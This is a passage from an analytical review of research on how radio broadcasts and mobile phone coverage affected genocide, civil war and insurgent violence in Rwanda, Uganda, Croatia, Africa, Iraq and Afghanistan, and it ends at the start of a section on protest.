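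Straus's strongest evidence is his 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators, chosen at random from prisoners in 15 prisons who had confessed and been sentenced. When asked whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85% of those who answered said no. Nobody named it as the main reason. Most said they were recruited in person by local leaders and groups of violent young men, who went to houses, markets and bars to collect Hutu men for manhunts and roadblocks. Prisoners may lie, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, so their denials are fairly persuasive.

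The interviews rule out the idea that radio drove most of the killing, but they are consistent with Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 10%, since about 15% of respondents said yes. A man who joined because a neighbour fetched him would also truthfully answer no, even if the neighbour had acted on a broadcast. Prisoners who said that the radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence. Straus cautions that these men may simply have been extremists who liked the station. Still, his description of RTLM as a catalyst for a small number of hard-core killers, who then recruited others, matches the estimated spillovers well.

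### Reception and listening

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) accepts the reception maps but argues that reception is a poor proxy for listening. Many Rwandans farmed hillsides, where signals are better than in the valleys, and studies of Zambia and Kenya found that rural men often took portable radios to work. People also listened together. One survivor told Li that groups of up to 100 gathered outdoors to hear RTLM and plan the next day's killing. A militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of households, yet Danning calculates from the maps that only 19.8% of the population had reception.

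If he is right, listening varied less from village to village than reception did. This does not obviously weaken the finding. Suppose one village has reception on a tenth of its land and another on half, but most men in both hear RTLM. The two villages should then have similar levels of violence, and a study based on reception should find little or no effect. Yanagizawa-Drott found one anyway. His national estimate of 51,000 also treats villages with no signal and no covered neighbours as unaffected, so it would be too low if people there were listening. Some of the measured spillover might come from people listening in a neighbouring village, but that should have raised individual violence as well.

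The objection would be damaging if errors in the maps were correlated with violence. Danning suggests this could have happened through a government resettlement programme that had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms. The choice between them may have depended on the same terrain that shapes the predicted signal. Yanagizawa-Drott controls for altitude and ruggedness, which should remove much of this problem, but neither he nor Danning has data on where people in each village listened.

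Danning also tested whether coverage helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this over 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the full model picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, and the model without RTLM coverage did so 64.5% of the time. The results for militia violence and individual violence were similar.

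FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence* presents this as evidence that the radio was unlikely to have caused violence. FIRE is an American free-speech group that employed Danning. The inference is too strong. The number of participants per village had a mean of 388 and a standard deviation of 329, so a factor that typically shifts the number by 12% will seldom change which of two villages ranks higher. A small effect on each village can still add up to tens of thousands of people. The test does show that a map of RTLM's signal would have been almost no help in predicting where the killing would be worst.

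In a 2017 study described by Danning, the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed Yanagizawa-Drott's data by commune and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. Her earlier work did find that killing started sooner in communes with better coverage. Comparing communes is a less reliable way to isolate the effect of radio, because they differ in many ways that villages within a commune do not, including their distance from the front line and the size of their Tutsi population. Still, if RTLM caused a tenth of the violence, one might expect some sign of it at this larger scale, and its absence casts more doubt on the national figure than on the difference between neighbouring villages.

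The evidence supports a real but limited effect of hate radio on participation, probably concentrated among the militias. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate holds up against the objections about exposure and the start of the violence, and it fits the interviews. The lack of listening data and the result for communes are stronger objections, but they mostly concern the size of the effect.

### Mobilised supporters, defeated government

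RTLM helped the government recruit people for the genocide, but the government lost the war. The station kept broadcasting until mid-July 1994, when the RPF seized power, about three months after the hard-liners had taken it.

RTLM was a clear gain for the incumbent if the outcome is support for its campaign, but not if the outcome is survival in office, since the incumbent lost power. Entrenchment is harder to judge, because radio can make a government's fall less likely without preventing it.

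Straus thinks that RTLM helped the hard-liners to dominate moderate Hutu, which would have strengthened their hold on what remained of the state. But men who manned roadblocks and hunted civilians were not holding back the RPF's army, and the massacres put foreign support at risk. Li repeats a story about a prominent extremist who stopped a militiaman from harassing Tutsi children by telling him that France would stop supplying arms if the killing of children continued. Yanagizawa-Drott's village comparisons cannot show which of these effects was larger.

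How this case is coded also depends on the start date. In early 1994 the government included opposition parties and had signed a peace agreement with the RPF. RTLM attacked that agreement and ridiculed a serving minister, so to him it was a challenger's station, although the president was its largest shareholder. A researcher who starts the count then could record a success for the challengers, who held the government by mid-April, while one who starts on 7 April would record an incumbent's failed attempt to stay in power. It is most defensible to treat RTLM as evidence that radio can mobilise an incumbent's supporters, and to code its effect on entrenchment as unknown.

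Rwanda is also an imperfect example of a weak state. Its army was losing territory, but its local officials could reach almost every household and had long organised compulsory communal labour. RTLM's announcers invoked that labour when they told listeners to go to "work". Straus counts this local capacity among the three main causes of the genocide, alongside the war and a history of ethnic classification. RTLM's calls might have achieved less in a country without officials and militias ready to act on them. When the RPF won, it also took over the state's transmitters, and Radio Rwanda, which had opposed the RPF, became the new government's main outlet.

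## Government and foreign radio around civil wars

The government that the RPF defeated in 1994 had used radio to divide Rwandans. The RPF then used Radio Rwanda to persuade them that they were one people, so Rwanda is a good place to study whether radio can help a government rebuild its authority after a civil war. In central Africa, much weaker governments left village stations and foreign donors to do most of the broadcasting that urged rebels to return home. In Croatia, the broadcasts came from Serbia, which Croats had recently fought.

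### Radio Rwanda under Kagame

Paul Kagame, who had commanded the RPF's army, became president in 2000. His government made it illegal to mention ethnicity in public, dropped it from the census and rewrote school textbooks. Radio Rwanda, which had the widest coverage of any station, carried the same message. Most private stations stuck to entertainment for fear of punishment.

In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) measured ethnic attitudes among 438 farmers from 52 villages in 2013 and 2014. Like Yanagizawa-Drott in his study of RTLM, they used the fact that hills block radio signals, and compared villages in the same district with and without a usable signal. They controlled for distance and travel time to the three nearest transmitters, and for whether RTLM had reached the village in 1994. In a later phone survey of 154 participants, people in villages with reception were about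 40 percentage points more likely to listen to Radio Rwanda regularly. The RTLM studies had no such evidence on listening.

Rwanda's government does not normally let researchers ask people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi, so Blouin and Mukand asked about sources of income, including a fund for genocide survivors that only Tutsi can claim from.

| Measure | Average without reception | Estimated change with reception |
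|---|---|---|
| Memory errors that confuse two men of the same ethnicity | 86% | −10 to −13 points |
| Chosen work partners from the other ethnic group | 42% | +16 to +17 points |
| Stated trust in the "other community" (scale of 1 to 4) | 2.92 | +0.25 to +0.27 |
| Private offer to a stranger from the other group, out of 600 francs | 325 | +149 to +169 |

For the memory test, an interviewer laid out photographs of eight men, four Hutu and four Tutsi, and read a neutral sentence about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later the interviewer read the sentences again and paid participants for matching each one to the right man. Everyone made mistakes. Three of the seven wrong photographs show a man of the same ethnicity as the right one, so if people guessed at random, about 43% of their mistakes would be between men of the same ethnicity. In villages without reception the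 figure was 86%, which suggests that people were sorting the men into Hutu and Tutsi without being asked to.

The offers come from a trust game in which one player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and chose how much to pass to a stranger. The interviewer doubled the amount passed, and the stranger decided how much to return. Radio Rwanda had no clear effect on offers to people of the same ethnicity, so it does not seem to have made listeners more trusting in general.

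The four results are not equally strong. Only 92 people played the private game with someone from the other group. Before adjustment, offers were lower in villages with reception, and became higher only after Blouin and Mukand controlled for district and distance. The survey result on trust is weaker still, because there were fairly large differences even at signal strengths that should not matter.

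### Attitudes in a country with informants

Critics of Kagame's government argue that Rwandans have learned to hide what they think. The law on "genocide ideology" is vague enough to cover mockery and "stirring up ill feelings". The RPF has informants in the villages, and people they suspect of ethnic prejudice can lose access to cooperatives or go to jail. The government approved the study in advance, and each village's political representative supplied the list of possible participants.

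Blouin and Mukand used the trust game to check whether people were pretending in public. A roll of a die decided whether a player's offer stayed private or was posted on a board for the others to see. In villages without reception, public offers were about a quarter higher than private ones, though the gap was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same. Blouin and Mukand take this as a sign that the radio brought private behaviour into line with public behaviour.

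A less hopeful explanation, which Blouin and Mukand acknowledge, is that Radio Rwanda's listeners made generous offers in both versions because they doubted that anything they did was private. The memory test is the best evidence against this, since participants had little reason to suspect it concerned ethnicity. Listeners may have made more errors overall, which could push their answers toward random guessing, but the effect fell only from 13 points to about 10 when Blouin and Mukand compared people with the same number of errors.

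I therefore think the change in attitudes is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the trust game implies. Its link to Kagame's survival is much less certain. The RPF's leaders are mostly Tutsi and most Rwandans are Hutu, so a challenger who appealed to Hutu as a group would be an obvious threat. Weaker ethnic identity makes that appeal less effective, but it could also make it easier for Hutu and Tutsi to oppose the government together. Nobody in the study answered questions about support for Kagame or willingness to protest, and all 52 villages lived under the same army, police and informants.

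Rwanda also still had a strong state, and Blouin and Mukand warn that changing attitudes may be easier where the government allows no rival media. They had no evidence on whether the new attitudes would last if Kagame's priorities shifted or a new government took power.

### Messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Joseph Kony formed the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in northern Uganda in 1988 to fight President Yoweri Museveni, who had taken power two years earlier. The LRA abducted children and forced them to fight. Uganda offered its members an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. Radio stations in the northern towns of Lira and Gulu began broadcasting appeals in which parents promised to forgive their children and former fighters described their new lives. The stations also explained how to surrender safely.

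In 2008 the armies of Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan attacked the LRA's camps in Congo. The group scattered in small bands across remote parts of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, where governments had little presence and radio was the only way to reach the fighters. The American charity Invisible Children and the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo helped communities build or enlarge stations. Radio Zereda, in the Central African Republic, had run on a car battery with an umbrella frame for an antenna, but by 2011 its signal reached almost 200 kilometres. Ross (2016), in *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo*, notes that the expanded programme also worked with military forces.

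Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, studied whether these broadcasts worked. They asked station operators for technical details and the history of their defection messages, then used terrain to predict where each signal reached between 2008 and 2015. They divided the region into squares 14 kilometres wide and calculated how much messaging each received. A square half covered by a station with 40 minutes of messages a day counted as receiving 20 minutes. They compared these figures with a database of LRA attacks and returning fighters.

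Because stations opened and expanded in different years, Armand and colleagues could follow the same square over time. Exposure also depended on the chance overlap of signals from several stations. Their results held when they controlled for military activity, mobile coverage and other FM radio. Placebo stations placed at random on the map had no effect.

According to *Rebel radio* (2020), an American Economic Association summary of the published study, the broadcasts prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 recorded returnees, or 14%. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%. In their 2018 draft, Armand and colleagues had estimated 2,222 to 2,586 deaths prevented and 520 returnees. Because the totals fell by about half between versions, they are best treated as a rough guide to the size of the effect,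 though its direction is the same in both.

In the draft, small amounts of messaging had almost no effect, while more than an hour a day reduced deaths by nearly 15% and raised the number of returnees by 6%. Abductions did not change significantly. Looting increased, apparently because a shrinking group had to steal more food and supplies to survive.

Armand and colleagues could not observe who was listening, but about two-thirds of the former fighters they surveyed in northern Congo had heard the messages on the radio while in the LRA. Fighters who stayed may have heard less, especially if their commanders kept radios from them. Spillover could bias the totals in either direction, since commanders might lead their men out of range, while a fighter who defects also stops attacking villages that have no reception.

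Researchers writing for Good Authority found that the messages depended on fighters believing the state's promise that they would not face prosecution in Uganda or at The Hague, and that the best messages addressed particular LRA commanders. Broadcasts also worked better when cotton prices were high. Armand and colleagues could not establish why, but one likely reason is that higher prices made farming a better alternative to fighting.

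This is the clearest evidence that radio can weaken an armed challenger in places that the state barely controls. It is much weaker evidence about who holds power, because the LRA no longer threatened Museveni once it had left Uganda, and it did not directly threaten the governments of the countries it moved to. In 2013 a different rebel coalition overthrew the president of the Central African Republic while stations there were still broadcasting to the LRA. Messages telling abducted Ugandans to go home were irrelevant to that coalition, which had its own grievances and leaders.

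### Serbian radio in Croatia

Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, and Serb forces occupied the region beside the Serbian border until 1995. The war killed about 20,000 people. Serbian public radio broadcasts to Serbs in Serbia, but its signal still reaches some Croatian villages in that region. Croats understand it easily because the two languages are similar.

DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, took a portable radio to the centre of 139 villages to test whether it could pick up the Serbian stations. They also predicted signal strength for all 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. In a street survey of 70 people in nine villages, 26% of respondents in villages with reception said they never listened to Serbian radio, compared with 62% in the others. Many seemed to tune in for the music, since some popular Serbian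 singers cannot perform in Croatia.

In the 2007 election, extreme nationalist Croatian parties' vote share was 2.6 percentage points higher where Serbian radio was available, compared with an average share of about 7%. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the radio persuaded 3% to 4% of the people it reached to vote for these parties, compared with 9.8% for Nazi radio in 1933.

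They also ran an experiment in the border city of Vukovar, where students heard recordings of radio news and songs. Students who heard Serbian public radio expressed more hostility to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio. An independent Serbian station had a smaller effect. The public radio recording was a strong example of the material, since one of its songs praised a paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia.

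The village results have weaknesses. Only 16 of the 139 villages had reception. Signal strength also falls with distance from the transmitter, and when the researchers accounted for this by controlling for what the signal would have been without hills, the result from the portable radio was no longer significant, though the result from predicted signal strength still was. Neither reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, nor reception of popular Croatian stations had an effect on the nationalist vote. The 2011 election gave similar results to 2007. The 2003 election showed little effect near the border, perhaps because engineers were still repairing transmitters and many refugees had not yet returned.

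The vote for the moderate nationalist HDZ, which had governed Croatia since 2003, was lower where Serbian radio was available, most clearly in the results based on signal strength. The Social Democrats, the main opposition, gained in some versions of the analysis. Serbian radio thus seems to have reduced the incumbent's vote, but a few points in a small border region could hardly have decided the election. The HDZ still finished first nationally in 2007 and stayed in office. Serbia's government gained nothing obvious from provoking its neighbours, and the study did not measure the broadcasts' effect on voters in Serbia, their intended audience.

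Croats moved away from the broadcaster's view of the war, so in a weak state, radio from a hostile neighbour could rally people behind their government as easily as turn them against it. In Croatia, though, the parties that gained were more nationalist than the government.

### Radio and civil war across countries

Evidence from a few villages or one rebel group cannot show whether radio makes civil war less likely in general. Warren, whose later African surveys linked radio with less violence, compared whole countries in 2014 and found that large-scale civil violence since the Second World War was much less likely in those with dense mass media. Warren attributes this to economies of scale. Once a government has a national station, reaching another million listeners costs it almost nothing, while rebels must spread their message by slower means, which makes it harder for them to recruit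 an army.

The correlation is consistent with this argument, but also with others. Rich countries with effective governments have more radios and newspapers, but they also have better roads, more police and fewer desperate young men, which could explain why they have fewer civil wars. Controlling for income removes only part of this difference, because a state's strength is hard to measure. Civil wars also destroy transmitters and ruin the businesses that pay for them, so war can cause scarce media as well as result from it. None of the comparisons between countries has a natural experiment like the one the Rwandan hills provided to separate these possibilities.

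Media density also measures how many people can receive broadcasts, and the argument depends on the assumption that the government controls most of what they hear. In Liberia's civil war, the rebel leader Charles Taylor gained control of the state's shortwave station, and most Liberians outside the capital got their news from it. He won the presidency in 1997. At least until that election, Liberia is a case of radio helping a challenger.

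Dense media may also do little against a coup. They are supposed to prevent mass recruitment, but a coup can succeed with only a few army units in the capital. A national radio station may even help the plotters, who commonly seize it early to announce that the government has fallen.

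## Mobile phone coverage and armed violence in Africa, Iraq and Afghanistan

Warren argues that radio favours governments, which can reach a mass audience more cheaply than rebels can. Mobile phones reduced this advantage. By 2007, mobile networks covered many parts of Africa that had never had landlines. Rebels could direct distant units by phone, and civilians could use the same networks to report rebels.

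### Coverage and violence across Africa

In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) expected rebels to gain the most from mobile phone coverage. A rebel takes on the danger of an attack, but everyone who opposed the government benefits if it falls, so each person has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Commanders with phones can check that their men are doing their part. They can also bring scattered units together for one attack, which government armies could already do. Not every fighter needs a phone, since a group or a village can share one.

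To test this, they divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres wide. Maps from the mobile companies' trade association showed some coverage in 37% of the squares in early 2007. The researchers measured violence with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of events in which at least one person died, which its staff compile largely from news reports. In 2008, 3.3% of the squares had such an event. The list includes battles with the government, fighting between other armed groups and killings of civilians, so more violence does not necessarily mean rebels were winning.

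| Comparison | Estimated effect of coverage on the yearly chance of violence |
|---|---|
| Squares with and without coverage, 2008 | +0.5 percentage points |
| The same, allowing for differences between countries | +1 to +3 points |
| The same squares over time, 2008–2010 | +1.2 points |
| Instrumental variable | +18 to +29 points |

Every comparison except the third controls for population, income, mountains, past conflict, and distance to the capital and the border. In the first, a typical square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence, so an increase of half a percentage point makes violence about 50% more likely.

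Following the same squares over time is more reliable, but the share of squares with coverage rose only from 36.9% to 42.5% over the three years. The estimate therefore depends on about 600 squares, most of which gained coverage in the last year.

The instrumental variable was the World Bank's score for the quality of each country's regulation, because companies built more towers where governments let them compete. The method assumes that regulation affects violence only through coverage. But every square in a country has the same score, so the method in effect compares countries, and countries with good regulators differ from others in many ways. An increase of 18 to 29 points is also hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence.

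### Whether phones cause violence or news of it

Journalists are more likely to hear about a killing if a witness can phone them. This creates *reporting bias*, which arises when a technology changes the share of events that get reported, whether or not it changes how many occur. Suppose two areas each have 100 deadly attacks, and newspapers report 57 in the area with mobile coverage and 50 in the area without it. A researcher who relied on newspapers would conclude that mobile coverage raised violence by 14%, although it had no effect.

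Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, checked for this bias in Afghanistan, where military records include almost every insurgent attack. He identified which of those attacks had appeared in the international news, and found that attacks were more likely to appear there if the area had mobile phone coverage. Mobile coverage seemed to increase violence when he used only the attacks in the news, but he found no effect when he used all the attacks in the military records.

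There is no comparable military record for Africa, so Weidmann devised a test that needs only the news-based list. Reporters will probably hear about an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has phone coverage, but without coverage they may miss one that kills a single person. If phones mainly increase reporting, their apparent effect should shrink as attacks become deadlier. Weidmann repeated the analysis on successive groups of African events, from the least deadly to the most. The effect did shrink, and he concluded that reporting bias accounted for much of it. The test is not decisive, because the effect would also shrink if phones were more useful for small attacks than for large ones.

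Shapiro and Weidmann also point out that news reports often name only the nearest large town, so the person compiling the data may place a rural attack in a town, where phone companies tend to build first. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had already repeated their analysis using only events whose location was known at least to the district, and got similar results. To defend the data, they had also compared its map of Sierra Leone's civil war, fought before phones were common there, with a map from a household survey of violence, and the two looked much alike.

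*A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) replies directly to Weidmann. Its first objection is that his test depends on how researchers count the dead. The Uppsala list gives both a best estimate and a high estimate of deaths for each event. By the best estimate, 325 events in 2008 killed one person or nobody, so there is little to rank them by. According to the reply's *Supplementary Appendix*, the effect of phone coverage shrinks with severity when the ranking uses the high estimates but not when it uses the best ones. In comparisons of the same squares over time, the effect stayed level or grew with severity, the opposite of what reporting bias predicts.

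They also simulated the missing reports by adding invented events to squares without phone coverage or recorded violence and re-estimating the effect. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several assumptions about how much the news had missed. In the worst case, they assumed the news had reported only 75% of the events in uncovered areas that it would have reported with phone coverage. The comparison between squares still gave a positive effect in practically every run. The comparison over time did so in 86% of runs when they placed the invented events where violence was likely, and in 66% when they placed them at random.

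A positive effect can still be much smaller than the original estimate. If the news reported only 75% of events in uncovered areas, the true amount of violence there was a third higher than the recorded amount. An apparent increase of 50% would then be a true increase of about 12% (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125). The increase of 1.2 points over time, starting from 3.3%, is an apparent rise of about 35%, and the same correction reduces it to almost nothing. This rough arithmetic treats each violent square as having one event. The news is less likely to miss every event in a square with several, so the bias is smaller there.

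Pierskalla and Hollenbach think African reporting is probably better than the worst case, and they may be right. Phones probably made local violence in Africa somewhat more likely, but by less than Pierskalla and Hollenbach originally estimated, and the evidence is also consistent with an effect close to zero.

### New towers in Iraq

Mobile phones were rare in Iraq before the American-led invasion of 2003, and companies built a national network during the insurgency. Shapiro and Weidmann used records from Zain Iraq, the largest provider, to compare changes in violence between 2004 and 2009 with the opening of new towers. Districts that gained coverage had fewer insurgent attacks for most of the war. In the area immediately around a tower, usually a few kilometres across, new coverage reduced attacks by about 40% of their average level.

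Companies might have waited for an area to become calmer before building, which would make towers appear to reduce violence more than they did. To check this, Shapiro and Weidmann looked at towers that added capacity where phones already worked. A company worried about its staff and equipment would have waited for calm in these places too, but attacks with improvised bombs fell only around towers that brought substantial new coverage. Reporting bias cannot explain the result either, since it would make violence appear to rise when coverage arrived.

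The fall in bombings is surprising because phones made bombs easier to use. Insurgents could detonate a bomb by calling a phone attached to it, or a lookout could call the person with the trigger when a convoy was approaching. Shapiro and Weidmann think these advantages mattered less than the information that American and Iraqi forces got from phones.

Some of that information came from civilians. Many Iraqis disliked the insurgents enough to report them if it was safe, but not enough to join the police. People seen talking to soldiers could be killed, but with a mobile phone they could call from a private room or send a text. The occupation authorities set up a national tip line soon after the invasion and budgeted nearly $10 million to advertise it. In Baghdad they promoted it as a way to "fight the war in secret", and soldiers in many areas carried cards with the number.

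The forces could also listen to insurgents' calls and track their phones, which helped them find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006. Better targeting may also have produced more tips, because it let soldiers harm fewer civilians. Shapiro and Weidmann could not measure how much tips and interception each contributed, because data on informants and interceptions are secret.

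A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is very little for such a large reduction in attacks. But a large American military force was there and could act on a tip within hours, and most governments fighting rebels have no similar force.

### The edge of coverage in Afghanistan

The same authors thought they could not repeat this study in Afghanistan, because the main provider considered violence when deciding where to build and often switched towers on and off at the request of local Taliban commanders. Gonzalez (2022), in *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, avoids the problem by comparing one-kilometre squares on either side of the edge of coverage, far from the towers. Its data on attacks in 2012 come from international and Afghan forces.

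Near the edge of coverage, about 4% of squares without a signal had at least one attack during the year. A signal reduced the chance of an attack by 2.4 percentage points, or by about 2 points with more controls. It reduced the chance of a bomb explosion by 0.8 points, from 1.8%.

These results help explain Weidmann's finding that coverage made no difference to attacks in the Afghan military records. Companies cover towns and roads, where insurgents also find targets, so a broad comparison could miss a reduction in attacks. Neither study suggests that phones increased attacks in Afghanistan.

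The share of bombs that soldiers found and cleared before they exploded is better evidence for tip-offs. That share was about 60% in squares without coverage. Coverage raised it by almost 14 percentage points within two kilometres of a village but made no difference farther away. This pattern is consistent with villagers reporting bombs, although the difference between the effects near and far from villages is not itself statistically significant. Gonzalez (2021) found in *Cell Phone Access and Election Fraud* that the share of fraudulent votes was four percentage points lower at polling centres just inside the coverage area than at those just outside it. Afghans with phones seem to have monitored officials as well as insurgents.

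The 2022 working paper is unfinished, and its design has two weaknesses. Gonzalez chose the signal strength that counts as coverage partly because graphs showed a clear change in attacks there, which makes it easier to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect of coverage. Near that threshold, the average elevation of squares with and without a signal also differed by almost 700 metres. Gonzalez controlled for elevation and slope, but a difference this large makes it less plausible that only minor features of the terrain separated the two groups.

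The effect may also depend on whose side villagers are on. Gonzalez divided villages in the southeast by tribal confederation. Members of the Durrani, President Hamid Karzai's confederation, held most government jobs, while many Taliban leaders were Ghilzai. In Durrani villages, coverage reduced the chance of a nearby attack by about 14 percentage points, from 68%. In Ghilzai villages, the estimate was an increase of one point. This does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that coverage also reduced attacks where people favoured the insurgents, but the Ghilzai estimate is so imprecise that a reduction as large as the Durrani one is just within its range.

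### When coordination outweighs informing

Shapiro and Siegel built a model of the contest between rebels who coordinate and civilians who inform. Gonzalez uses a similar model that is easier to write down. Rebels first choose a level of violence, v, and civilians then decide whether to give the government information. They do so if:

v > n − g + (1 − τ)(R + T)/γ

Here n is how strongly civilians dislike being ruled by the government, g is the value of the public services it would provide, R is the punishment that rebels inflict on informers, and T is the difficulty of getting a message through. Phones reduce both R and T by a share τ. The government's ability to turn information into control of territory is γ, between 0 and 1.

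Suppose that n is 3, g is 2, R + T is 4 and γ is 0.5. Without phones, civilians stay silent until violence exceeds 9, because 3 − 2 + 4/0.5 = 9. If phones halve the burden of informing, the last term falls from 8 to 4 and the limit drops to 5. Rebels who had been operating near the old limit must then cut their attacks by almost half to avoid many more tips. Violence may therefore fall while the number of tips hardly changes, because the threat of informing is enough to restrain the rebels.

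Phones also make attacks easier to organise, which matters most when rebels are well below the limit. Suppose they have only enough men and money for a violence level of 4. Phones lower the limit from 9 to 5, but they also let the rebels do more with what they have, so violence can rise from 4 to 5. If the government is much worse at using information, with a γ of 0.1, the limit is 41 without phones and 21 with them. Both limits are too high for informing to restrain the rebels, so phones mainly help them coordinate.

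This is a plausible reason why phones reduced violence in Iraq and may have increased it in Africa. Pierskalla and Hollenbach suggest a similar explanation, since few African governments had tip lines or could monitor rebels' calls as well as the Americans could. But Shapiro and Siegel say their model is meant for governments that could control almost any area if they had enough information, such as Colombia's or Iraq's with American support, and does not suit wars against weak states, such as the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The model's prediction for a very low γ therefore falls outside the cases it was designed for.

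The model also shows why fewer attacks need not mean a safer government, since rebels who hold back to keep villagers quiet still have their men and weapons. Phones appear to have reduced attacks in parts of Afghanistan, but the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. In Iraq the insurgents lost ground while American troops were there, then captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, in 2014. Neither outcome proves that phones failed to help the government, which might have done worse without them.

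### Why some rebels attack towers

Rebels should want to destroy phone towers if phones help the government more, and to protect them if phones help the rebels more. According to Shapiro and Siegel's article for Good Authority, phones are more useful to rebels who want to set off a mass uprising or who rely heavily on bombs detonated by phone. They write that phones are more useful to the government if rebels can punish known informers but cannot monitor calls, and if the government can intercept calls and strike quickly.

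The Taliban ordered companies to turn off towers at night so that villagers could not phone in tips, and destroyed some that stayed on. Shapiro and Siegel suggest that the Taliban wanted to build support slowly in the countryside without attracting raids, and that villagers with phones threatened this plan. In India, Maoist Naxalite rebels also attacked towers, and the government planned to put new ones inside police bases. Thailand's government, by contrast, believed that phones helped separatists in the south, and in 2005 it tightened identity checks on phone users.

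Iraqi insurgents attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, even though new coverage reduced their attacks. Shapiro and Siegel explain this by the strategy of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which in 2006 attacked Shia targets partly to provoke Shia militias into retaliating against Sunnis. The group hoped the retaliation would lead Sunnis to mobilise, which phones would have made easier. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that the insurgents must have miscalculated. Whether rebels attack phone towers is therefore better evidence of their beliefs about phones than of the phones' effect on violence.

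Arslan (2023), in *Information and Communication Technologies and the Dynamics of Civil Conflict*, argues that rebels attack telecommunications when they see a serious risk to their survival, especially when they face armies skilled at finding and targeting fighters. This supports Shapiro and Siegel's account of Afghanistan. It also means that rebels are most likely to cut off phones where phones would help the government most, so governments may not get some of the benefit that the Iraqi results imply.

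### Ethnic groups and landlines

In *Ethnic conflict goes mobile* (2015), Bailard studied ethnic groups rather than map squares because ethnic groups can organise rebellions. The data cover 599 groups in 121 countries from 2007 to 2009. For each group, Bailard calculated the share of its territory with mobile coverage, giving more weight to densely populated areas. The outcome was whether the group was involved in an armed conflict with its government that caused at least 25 battle deaths. Newspapers are much less likely to miss a conflict of this size than a single killing, so reporting bias should matter less here than in the African study.

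Each extra percentage point of mobile phone coverage multiplied the odds of conflict by 1.019, so ten extra points would raise them by about 21%. The result is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, and much of it comes from comparing different groups rather than following the same group as coverage expanded. Bailard controls for income, the quality of government and the time since a group's last conflict, but groups also differ in ways that are hard to measure.

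Bailard expected phones to matter most where people had few landlines. In countries with fewer than 34 landlines per 100 people, the effect was slightly larger and significant at the 5% level. It was not significant in the other countries, but there were only 18 of them, with 59 groups, which is too few to show that phones made no difference there.

There are two reasons to expect a larger effect where landlines were scarce. Phones gave ordinary people in these countries a means of communication that only elites had had before. Their leaders were also unused to opponents who could organise quickly over long distances, so they were more likely to misjudge how far they could push them. If the second reason is important, challengers' advantage may be temporary, because governments can learn.

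Bailard also found that the effect of coverage varied with a group's size, how concentrated its population was and how rural its territory was, which suggests that phones made organising easier. The effect also varied with the group's political status and the strength of the country's democracy, so phones may also have helped people share grievances. Bailard could not separate these explanations and did not examine whether the groups that fought their governments won anything.

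### Mobile and satellite internet

Most of this evidence comes from networks that carried little more than calls and texts. Smartphones also let armed groups and civilians send videos and maps. De Bruijn's *Digital Communication as a Weapon* (2025) finds that Malians have used digital connections both to reduce the violence of the war there and to stoke it. *The Smartphone Connects in Violent Conflicts*, an ethnographic study of the same war, describes how individuals, communities and the state all use phones to share news, spread propaganda and organise action. Such studies show how people use the technology, but they cannot show whether there would have been less violence without it.

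*Did 3G Make Afghan Insurgents Fight More Effectively?* (Arslan, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) argues that 3G, the first widely used mobile internet, can make insurgents more effective where they already use phones. Leaders can supervise and indoctrinate their fighters more closely, share techniques and coordinate attacks as they happen. The study's outcomes include coordinated attacks in several places at once, which depend on communication more directly than the total number of attacks does. A rebel force could carry out fewer attacks overall because of informers and still become better at the complicated ones.

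Governments can gain from the internet too. Arslan argues that a state with a large stake in internet providers can watch users more closely and detect a rebellion before it grows. A government can also cut a network it controls. Both advantages depend on people using local networks, and armed groups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, increasingly have an alternative to them.

Portable satellite kits can connect a camp to the internet without a local tower. According to ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, jihadist groups in Africa have begun using these kits and drones. Some of these groups can disrupt communications infrastructure and threaten capitals such as Bamako and Mogadishu. Military governments in the Sahel have responded by legalising satellite internet to control it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, judges that this lets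 officials see more of what lawful users do but does not reliably keep armed groups offline.

In the model, phones made both informing and attacking easier because informants and attackers used the same towers. An armed group with its own satellite link can destroy a district's towers and still coordinate its attacks, but villagers there can no longer report them by phone.

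## Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Most people who oppose an African government never join an armed group, but phones can help them protest by letting them hear how others are faring and find out where a crowd will gather. Many writers have therefore called phones and the internet "liberation technology". Manacorda and Tesei (*Liberation Technology*, 2019) tested this idea across almost all of Africa and found that phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly.

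### Good years and bad years

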